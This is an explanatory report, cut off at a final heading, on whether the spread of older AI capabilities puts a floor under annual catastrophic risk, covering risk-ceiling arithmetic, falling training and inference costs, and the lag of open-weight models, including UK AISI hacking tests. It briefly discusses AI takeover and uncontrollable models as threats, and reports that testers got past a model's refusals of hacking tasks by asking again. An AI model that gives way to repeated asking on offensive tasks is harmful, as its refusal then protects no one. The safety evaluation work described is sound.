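# Does the spread of older AI capabilities put a floor under annual catastrophic risk?

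## What is a hazard floor, and why would it defeat a falling risk ceiling?

AI risk researchers use *catastrophe* to mean harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of infrastructure that millions of people depend on, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Some of them propose a *risk ceiling*, the highest probability of catastrophe that a policy permits over a given period. The ceiling would apply to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models at any given time. A declining ceiling drops every year, so the permitted risks of all future years can add up to a small total even if AI development never stops.

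A falling risk ceiling would be defeated by a *hazard floor*, a positive level below which the annual probability of catastrophe does not fall, whatever frontier developers do. The usual reason to expect one is *diffusion*, the growth over time in the number of actors who can use a given capability. Suppose three companies have a dangerous ability this year, and ten years later anyone with a good computer has it too. The three companies could then meet any ceiling a regulator set, but the danger from everyone else would not fall.

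In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests a flat ceiling on risk. For example, each frontier company might have to stay under 1% existential risk per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group designed this ceiling for the short period in which AI systems take over AI research. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord instead called for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", and *What is existential security* reproduces his arithmetic. At a steady 1% risk per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be about 90.5%.

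### How annual risks add up

The *hazard rate* is the probability of a catastrophe per year, given that none has yet occurred. *Cumulative risk* is the sum of the annual hazards over all the years considered. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, link the two to the probability of survival. In a yearly version of their formula, the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is

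$$S_T = e^{-(\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_T)}$$

where δ with a subscript is the hazard in that year. (They work in continuous time, with an integral in place of the sum.) The exponential appears because each year multiplies the chance of having survived so far by a factor of e to the minus δ, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For a hazard of 1% the factor is 0.99005, so at small values it hardly matters whether one thinks of a rate or of a plain yearly probability.

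Unlike a probability, cumulative risk can exceed 100%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard. Over a year, the cumulative risk is 12% and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 139%.

If cumulative risk approaches a finite total X as the years go on without limit, the chance of surviving indefinitely is e to the minus X, which is above zero, but if cumulative risk grows without bound, that chance is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite, which means, roughly, that the world must be on course to become ever safer. A constant hazard rules out long-run survival, however small it is, because the cumulative risk keeps growing without bound.

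Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, reached the same result for anything that might last indefinitely, such as a civilization or the data on a hard drive. He added a measure called "years at risk", which is the number of years at the first year's hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole declining future. If each year's hazard is a fraction b of the previous year's, the years at risk equal 1/(1 − b).

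### A ceiling of 1% that halves every year

If the ceiling starts at 1% and halves each year (b is one half in Eubanks's terms), the permitted hazards are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. They sum to 2%, so the entire future is as dangerous as two years at the first-year ceiling, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 98%. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real risk.

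Suppose next that older, widely held AI models add a constant hazard of 0.05% a year, or one chance in 2,000.

| Year | Ceiling for that year | Sum of ceilings so far | Constant hazard | Sum of constant hazard so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.0625% | 1.94% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 6 | 0.03125% | 1.97% | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 2.00% | 0.05% | 0.50% |
| 40 | almost zero | 2.00% | 0.05% | 2.00% |
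| 100 | almost zero | 2.00% | 0.05% | 5.00% |

The constant hazard stays below the ceiling for five years but exceeds it in the sixth, even if frontier developers contribute no risk. By the tenth year it is about 26 times the ceiling. After 40 years, this hazard alone has added up to 2%, the total risk that the ceiling was meant to allow for all time. Tightening the schedule does not help, because a ceiling that falls tenfold each year drops below the 0.05% hazard in its third year. A regulator could count this hazard toward the developers' limit or track it separately, but the total risk would be the same.

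The research group Rethink Priorities put such a curve into a model of extinction risk, in the report under discussion in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*:

$$r(t) = r_0 e^{-\lambda t} + r_\infty$$

The first term is a risk that decays at rate λ, and the second is the floor. Work on the first term alone does not change the floor, however successful it is.

A strict floor is enough to make cumulative risk infinite, but it is not necessary. A hazard of 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on) falls towards zero and eventually passes below any floor. Its sum still has no limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed 0.5%, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. In Eubanks's examples, a hazard that falls even slightly faster, as 1/t^(1 + ε) for year t and any positive ε, has a finite sum.

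Two hazards with infinite sums can still differ enormously in practice. The 1%-over-t hazard adds up to about 14% after a million years, and would take something like 10³⁰ years to bring the chance of catastrophe to one half. The constant 0.05% hazard would take about 1,400 years. A hazard can therefore fail the mathematical test and still be very safe on any timescale that a government plans for. A floor matters mainly because its sum grows in proportion to time.

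Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a case closer to the worry about diffusion, in which technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k and safety measures multiply it by (1 + t)^−2. The total hazard over all time is finite if k is below 1, but if k is 1.5 it is infinite, even though each year is safer than the last. Steady improvement therefore does not by itself show that a risk budget will hold.

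A falling *estimate* of the hazard shows even less. One commenter on the Rethink Priorities report imagined a civilization that faces the same extinction risk every century but doesn't know how large it is, so it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. As long as it survives, it should put the chance of extinction at 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, and 1/(n + 1) in the nth. The estimate falls because survival is evidence that the risk was low all along, but the risk itself never changes.

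### State risk and transition risk

Gan credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the distinction between state risk and transition risk. *State risk* accrues for as long as some condition lasts, as the risk of nuclear war does while nuclear arsenals exist. *Transition risk* comes once, in passing from one condition to another, for instance when a company trains a model whose properties nobody yet knows. Anders Sandberg illustrated the difference with survival curves in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*. Under a constant state risk, the curve falls exponentially forever, while a transition risk lowers it once, by a fixed proportion. If the transition has no effect on later hazards, its date does not change the probability of surviving to any given point after it.

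Diffusion produces state risk, which a pause in frontier development would not end. Gan points out that even for frontier models, a pause removes the danger of each new step but not the danger of having models of the current capability in the world. In Gan's model, that remaining hazard shrinks over time because safety research builds up knowledge that scales down every later hazard. This is a reasonable assumption about a model that a company runs on its own servers and can correct. It is much less reasonable for *open weights*, model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, because nobody can recall them and whoever has a copy can decline every safety improvement.

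Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the present level of technology carries state risk, stopping there makes eventual catastrophe certain, whereas faster progress can shorten the dangerous period. In the abstract of their December 2025 revision, they say growth could lower risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety. But faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, according to a passage of the revision that the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reprinted. The growth rate that minimizes total risk may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

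A permanent floor undermines the case for acceleration as much as the case for a falling ceiling, because both policies depend on the floor eventually disappearing. The 2024 text states that if advanced technology never drives the hazard towards zero, a catastrophe is inevitable and acceleration cannot change its probability.

### Which catastrophes, and over how long

In the formulas above, counting stops after the first catastrophe. That is right for extinction or an irreversible AI takeover, but wrong for catastrophes that can recur, such as a pandemic that kills a million people or an attack that shuts down a country's power grid for a month.

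Sandberg's model handles both kinds. If disasters arrive at a rate λ per year and a share p of them is terminal, the chance that the species survives to year t is

$$S(t) = e^{-p\lambda t}$$

If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the catastrophes covered by the constant 0.05% annual hazard would end civilization, the terminal hazard is 0.0005% a year, and a 2% budget for terminal risk lasts 4,000 years instead of 40. For the other ninety-nine in a hundred, an infinite sum of annual hazards implies only that some catastrophe will eventually occur if the hazard stays constant. The expected number per century, which here is 0.05, is more useful.

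The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant after the first disaster, because governments change laws and spend money in response. Ord told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that existential risks differ because they leave no next time in which to do better. Responses to recoverable disasters may therefore lower the floor under them, though only after terrible harm, while the floor under terminal disasters has to be lowered by foresight. The AI Futures Project recommends regulating several thresholds, from catastrophe up to extinction, and a floor could matter at one severity and be negligible at another.

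The planning horizon matters at least as much, because the risk from a floor accumulates every year. A floor of 0.05% a year causes a catastrophe with a probability of about 1% over 20 years, 5% over a century, 39% over a thousand years and more than 99% over ten thousand. The Rethink Priorities model used a long-run floor of one in 10,000 per year by default. In the discussion of the report, one participant computed that this gives a 99% chance of surviving any given century, which looks mild, and another that it gives a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving a million years, which looks absurd. *What is existential security* considers a far lower risk over a far longer period. If the universe remains habitable for a trillion years, a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1%.

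So a planner with an end date can tolerate a floor if it is no higher than the risk budget divided by the number of years. This condition is easy to meet for the AI Futures Project's ceiling. In its example, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, which regulation reduces to about 40%. A background hazard of 0.05% a year would add less than a tenth of a percentage point over those 18 months. But a floor would defeat a more ambitious promise to keep the combined risk of all years within a fixed total.

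### Irreducible for whom?

People who call a hazard irreducible can mean that one developer cannot remove it, that all frontier developers together cannot, or that society cannot, and each of these claims is much stronger than the one before.

A single developer cannot remove the hazard, and a risk ceiling on one party can even raise the risk for the world. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly through ideas leaked from the frontier, with leakage accounting for 81% of its initial progress in the calibration. A monthly risk ceiling on the leader lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe but raises the global one, because the delay comes late in the process, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Gan presents these figures as a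 scenario, not as estimates.

A hazard floor, by definition, is one that all frontier developers acting together could not lower, and the argument supports this condition well. Once a capable model's weights are public, an agreement among the leading companies does not cover the copies. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that managing risk by influencing which systems exist and how they diffuse becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

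Frontier developers cannot withdraw capabilities that have already spread, but they do influence which current capabilities will spread, through what they publish and how well they protect it. A hazard that they cannot lower in 2040 may therefore depend on decisions they make now. The AI Futures Project lists this influence among the benefits of slowing American companies, because Chinese competitors would have weaker models to steal or to *distil* (use as teachers for their own models).

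That society as a whole cannot remove the hazard is a much stronger claim. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given level of diffusion of a given capability, and if that is possible at all, widespread access does not fix the hazard by itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of policy makes the disagreement precise. In it the hazard is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

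where A is the level of technology, x is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving it up for safety, and β is greater than both α and 1. Better technology raises the hazard and sacrifice lowers it. Suppose that society shrinks x as A to the power −s, with s between α/β and 1. (This is a simple rule for illustration, not the optimal policy they solve for.) Consumption, A times x, still grows. The hazard shrinks exponentially as technology grows at its steady rate, and cumulative risk is finite.

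That result depends on the form of the equation. Because x multiplies everything, enough sacrifice can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard also included a constant f that x does not affect, long-run survival would be impossible under any policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not include such a constant. The dispute over society's control is about whether f exists and for how long. A floor of 0.05% a year that lasts 30 years, until some defence or institution removes it, adds a serious but limited cumulative risk of about 1.5%.

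### The argument in five premises

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the argument that AI advances in fields such as coding and scientific research could make massively harmful attacks much easier, and that the world contains enough people who would carry them out. This is much of the reasoning behind the floor, although Toner argues that preventing the spread of AI is the wrong response. Extending the reasoning to all future years requires five premises.

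1. Capabilities spread. A *fixed capability*, meaning a set level of ability such as reliably finding a certain class of software flaw, passes from a few frontier developers to a large number of actors.
2. Some of the capabilities that spread are sufficient for a catastrophe, given the other skills and materials that their holders can obtain.
3. Some holders will use them. In each year the chance of a serious attempt stays above some positive level.
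4. Defences do not catch up. The chance that an attempt succeeds also stays above some positive level.
5. Governance cannot stop the spread, or take the capability back afterwards.

If all five premises hold in every future year, the annual hazard never falls below some positive number, cumulative risk is infinite, and no ceiling on frontier developers can change that. The reasoning is valid, but the second premise is hard to meet, because a model can be very useful to an attacker without being sufficient for anything. The other premises must hold permanently, so the argument fails if defences lag by ten years but arrive in the eleventh.

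Toner's own proposal targets the fourth premise. She calls the period before a dangerous capability becomes widespread, when people can foresee it or a few actors already have it, an *adaptation buffer*. This period gives society time to prepare. A buffer does not keep the capability scarce, but it helps if the preparations last after the buffer ends.

The third premise does not require any particular holder to be dangerous, because a tiny chance for each of very many actors can add up to a steady annual hazard, as in the two-parameter model of *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). This also ties the third premise to the fourth, since for small probabilities the annual hazard is roughly the expected number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. Assume again that the hazard starts at 0.05% a year. If the number of attempts stays constant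 and better defences halve the chance of success every decade, the hazard adds up to about 0.75% over all future time, which is well inside the 2% budget, and there is no floor. If the number of attempts also doubles every decade, the two trends cancel and the hazard stays at 0.05% a year.

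## Why does a given AI capability keep getting cheaper?

The floor argument's first premise is that a fixed capability spreads from a few frontier developers to many other actors. The main reason to expect this is that capabilities get cheaper. In 2017, training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million at cloud-computing prices, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use both cases to introduce a model of what different actors gain when costs fall.

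The two main costs of an AI model are *training*, the one-off process that sets its parameters, and *inference*, which is running the finished model to get answers. Both use *compute*, the arithmetic operations that specialized chips carry out. Someone who wants a capability can train a model that has it, pay to use someone else's model, or obtain a finished model without paying for its training.

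### What lowers the cost

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of training and inference. Between 2006 and 2021, the compute a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, according to the extended version of the same paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023).

Algorithmic progress means getting the same result from fewer operations, for instance through a better network design or better training data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracks the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made compute 11 times cheaper over the same seven years. The two gains multiply, so they would cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of about 480.

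In *distillation*, a developer sends a large model many questions, records its answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model needs less training than the large one did, and it is cheaper to run because it has fewer parameters. Distillation doesn't lower the cost of inventing a capability, because someone must build the large model first.

The price of using a trained model also falls when engineers find more efficient ways to run it, or when competition forces providers to accept smaller margins. Neither lowers the cost of training a model from scratch.

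Open release and theft let people use a model without training one themselves. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can have its capabilities for the cost of running it. Pilz and colleagues contrast open release with access through a product or an online interface, which the developer can control and withdraw. A thief who copies weights from a company's servers also avoids the training cost, but the capability spreads only to the thief unless the thief shares the weights.

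| Cause | Cheaper to build? | Cheaper to use? | No need to build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better training algorithms | Yes | Sometimes, if the model is smaller | No |
| Distillation | Yes, for a copy | Yes | No |
| Leaner inference and competition | No | Yes | No |
| Open release | No | Often, because many firms can host the model | Yes, for everyone |
| Theft of weights | No | No | Yes, for the thief |

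Someone can release or steal a model on any day, whereas the other causes work gradually. An annual rate of cost decline therefore shows how long a capability might stay scarce if nobody publishes or steals a model that has it, but the delay can be much shorter if someone does.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

The model of Pilz and colleagues has two conversions. Money buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware, and compute buys performance at a rate that depends on algorithms:

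$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance p. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance requires less money every year and more actors can afford it (the *access effect*). A given sum also buys more performance every year, for large and small investors alike (the *performance effect*).

Suppose the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls tenfold a year. A frontier company spends $1 billion on training every year, a mid-sized firm spends $10 million, and a hobbyist spends $10,000. If a new capability costs $1 billion at first, the company gets it immediately, the firm two years later and the hobbyist after five years. By then, the company's $1 billion buys a training run that would originally have cost $100 trillion.

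The frontier can therefore stay concentrated while older capabilities spread. The hobbyist is as far behind the company as ever, but has the old capability from the fifth year on. A hazard floor depends on the hobbyist having that capability, not on the size of the gap.

The illustration holds everyone's spending constant and gives everyone the same algorithms. But as Pilz and colleagues point out, the largest developers have raised their spending much faster than others, and they keep some of their discoveries to themselves. Both practices widen their lead. The lead shrinks when performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, a bigger budget brought almost no useful improvement, so everyone else could catch up.

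Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of large investors, which would give society some warning. They allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, so a specialized biological tool might be within reach of small actors from the start. A developer can also overlook a dangerous capability until the model is in wide use.

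They also come close to stating the floor argument for loss of control. Even if frontier developers correctly judge that a certain kind of model is uncontrollable and refuse to deploy it, falling costs let more and more people create one, which raises the chance that somebody eventually will.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of r every year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million after ln(1000)/ln(r) years. The table applies this to several rates of algorithmic progress. The last column also assumes that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper every year.

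| Annual fall in compute needed | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Years with cheaper hardware as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | About 20 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The threefold rate is the oldest estimate. Anson Ho and others made it in 2024 from several hundred language models released between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at *pre-training*, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since gained a great deal from later stages, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, so threefold may be too low for recent years.

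The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale of capability. They then described a model's capability C as

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where F is its training compute, k is the gain from adding compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, since a family shares one training recipe. With k in hand, they worked out b for the other models and found that among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/k) each year, which is about 6 at their average k of 0.168.

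The weak point is k, which is estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold annual fall and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues give an overall range of 1 to 50. The cost of the $1 billion run would take two decades to fall to $1 million if k were 1, meaning that algorithms do not improve at all, but less than two years if k were 50.

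They also left out distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. That makes sense for measuring how much algorithmic progress has contributed to the frontier, but diffusion depends on the cheapest way to reach a level that another developer has already reached. A follower can learn from the leader's outputs and knows in advance that the goal is attainable, so costs should fall faster for followers than the sixfold rate suggests.

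The 60-fold rate comes from an informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that tried to measure this catching up directly. The analysis tracked the least training compute any model had used so far to reach each of about a dozen levels on an index of test scores. The weighted average of these trends is a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. The trends for single levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so a few unusual models can change the average a lot. The method also makes recent models that spend extra compute on reasoning when they answer look more efficient than they are, because it counts only training compute. The 60-fold row is best read as a fast case.

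All these figures are for compute in the final training run. Pilz and colleagues stress that training an advanced model is a difficult engineering task that needs talented researchers, so $1 million would not be enough for a group without expertise. Even so, if the cost falls threefold or more a year, a billion-dollar run comes within a mid-sized company's budget in less than seven years. The difference between threefold and sixty-fold therefore matters little for a risk ceiling meant to hold for decades.

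### What it costs to use a model

Most people who use a capability never train a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured what these users pay to run one. For each model, it multiplied the number of *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) needed to complete a benchmark by the lowest price per token that any provider charged at the time. It then used a regression on prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how much the price of a fixed score fell each year.

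| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The main result is that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year among models that offered the best value when they appeared, meaning that no earlier model was both better and cheaper. Across all models, the declines were 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. The interval for software engineering includes values below 1, which would mean rising prices, so the data are compatible with no progress in that area. This uncertainty matters for this report because software skills are among the capabilities that worry people most.

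Earlier estimates tracked the price per token and found declines of up to 1,000-fold a year. The price of completing a task has fallen more slowly because recent models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more tokens.

To separate the causes, *The Price of Progress* compares open-weight models with the rest. Many firms can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of the hardware. For open models, the price of a fixed score fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics benchmarks. Dividing out hardware improvements leaves roughly 3-fold a year for better algorithms, including distillation. Prices fell faster for all models together, which suggests that competition among the owners of closed models explains part of the remaining decline.

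Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before, even though every older score has become cheaper. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. On the mathematics benchmark, a model costing 10 cents matched what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier. The access and performance effects therefore appear in the cost of use as well as in training.

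A company that serves a closed model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, however low its price. But in November 2025, open-weight models supplied much of the low- and middle-priced range on the science benchmark, while closed models held most of the top. This finding is more relevant to the floor, because it means people who want a capability that no company supervises can get it cheaply.

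### Gains that need a large budget

There is good evidence that small actors benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. The 2024 estimate by Ho and others implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain on small models. They took a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, removed its modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten, and others they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten. They could therefore account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

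Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements that help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and they extrapolate that it would need about 77 times as much at the largest budgets of 2017. They estimate that the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of the gains they can explain at 2023 scale (measured in logarithms).

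Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar pattern. In his team's tests on a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at every scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Improvements that need large compute budgets can reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, and Josephson guesses that they account for around 99% of the historical gain. One example is multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that did little for the small models its inventors tested in 2019 but became important once models grew.

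This should slow the last part of the fall in cost. A 100-fold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, while a 22,000-fold gain over the same period is about 2.5-fold a year. If small developers get only the lower rate plus cheaper hardware, the cost of training a given capability would take roughly nine years to fall from $1 million to $1,000. A capability might therefore reach mid-sized companies quickly and individuals much later.

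It is less clear how far this protects anyone. The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters for Gundlach and colleagues, and the conclusions about large budgets are extrapolations. Both teams also studied only pre-training, so their results do not cover distillation or the later stages of training. And a single developer with a large budget can give everyone else the benefit of methods that need scale by publishing its model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for its largest LLaMA 3.1 model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale. That kept them out of a hobbyist's training run, but the hobbyist could download V3 because DeepSeek released its weights.

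### Do small developers catch up in the end?

Hans Gundlach and others at MIT argued in 2025 that small developers will eventually draw level, or that "meek" models will inherit the earth. A *meek model*, in their sense, is one whose developer spends the same amount on training every year, while frontier developers spend exponentially more. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, restate the argument and set limits to it. It begins with *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The gap in loss between the two developers after t years is

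$$\Delta L = L_0\, m^{-\alpha t} - L_0\, n^{-\alpha t}$$

where L₀ is the avoidable loss that both start with and α is a constant. The factor m is the annual improvement in algorithms multiplied by that in hardware, which both developers enjoy, and n is m multiplied by the annual growth in the frontier developer's spending. The first term is the avoidable loss of the meek model and the second is that of the frontier model. The second shrinks faster, but both go to zero, so the gap between them must close.

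The gap in loss between the two models widens before it narrows. In an illustrative case, algorithms improve threefold a year, hardware improves 1.4-fold and frontier spending grows threefold. Halving the loss takes 90 times more compute, a figure that Fogelson and colleagues give for current scaling laws. The gap then peaks after a little over three years, at about 21% of the loss that both models started with. It is still 9% after ten years and falls to about 1% after twenty, so the losses could take longer to converge than most policies last.

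Whether the gap closes also depends on what one measures. Fogelson and colleagues prove that it closes for any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. For measures without a limit it usually persists or grows. (The exceptions are measures that increase more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, under some conditions on the shape of the curve.)

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a frontier model makes a mistake in 0.1% of the steps of a task and a meek model in 1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99% and 90% of the time. The longest task they can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 690 steps for the frontier model and 69 for the meek one. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the success rates on the ten-step task rise to 99.9% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from 9 percentage points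 to 0.9. The longest tasks grow to about 6,900 and 690 steps, so the frontier model can still handle tasks ten times as long, and the gap widens from about 620 steps to 6,200.

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that harm may depend on crossing a fixed threshold for tasks such as reproducing a software vulnerability or guiding a novice through a key step towards a weapon. Developers with less money may eventually cross such a threshold too. But a better-funded actor may keep a permanent advantage in quantities that have no natural limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can strike or the speed of exploitation.

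The floor argument does not require convergence. The meek developer can reach a fixed capability if its effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) keeps growing until it passes the required level, which can happen even on measures where the frontier stays ahead forever. The size of the lead matters more for the fourth premise, because defenders may be able to use the leader's newer models against attackers with older ones.

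Steady growth is still an assumption. Frontier companies could keep more of their discoveries secret, which would slow everyone else. Fogelson and colleagues reply that meek developers still catch up on limited measures as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely, though it may take them much longer. Hardware improvements could also slow down. But even if neither chips nor algorithms ever improved again, everyone who had a copy of already published weights and a computer able to run them would still have those capabilities.

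## How long do frontier capabilities take to become widely available?

The *capability lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in a more widely available one. Most measurements of open-weight models in 2026 gave a lag of three to ten months. The shortest lags tend to come from tests that developers can prepare for.

### Open models on a general index

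Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

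To test whether an open model was still significantly behind an older model, Epoch recalculated the uncertain index scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model could count as caught up while it was probably still behind. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

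The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. An 8-point gap is therefore about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter figure.

The lag also depends on which model one starts counting from. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. This is above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released eight months earlier, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier. Closed models had therefore been ahead of Kimi K2.6 for at least five months, but a downloadable model took about eight months to reach GPT-5's level. The uncertainty in each score is larger than these differences, so the example only illustrates the two ways of counting. Epoch's method gives the shorter interval, but the longer one matters more for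 a hazard floor, which depends on how long a fixed capability takes to spread.

### Hacking skills

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two open models, GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models.

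The larger test has 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. The tasks fall into four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

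AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier in hacking when it was released.

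AISI estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well, but V4-Pro's lag on the network attack must be longer than 7 months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it can't follow a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

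The open models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

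AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Every lag in this section has the same limit, because researchers take a current open model and look back for a closed model of equal ability. A jump at the frontier doesn't affect the measured lag until an open model matches it. If matching a jump takes two years, the measured lag will look short at first.

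### Have open models reached the level of April 2026?

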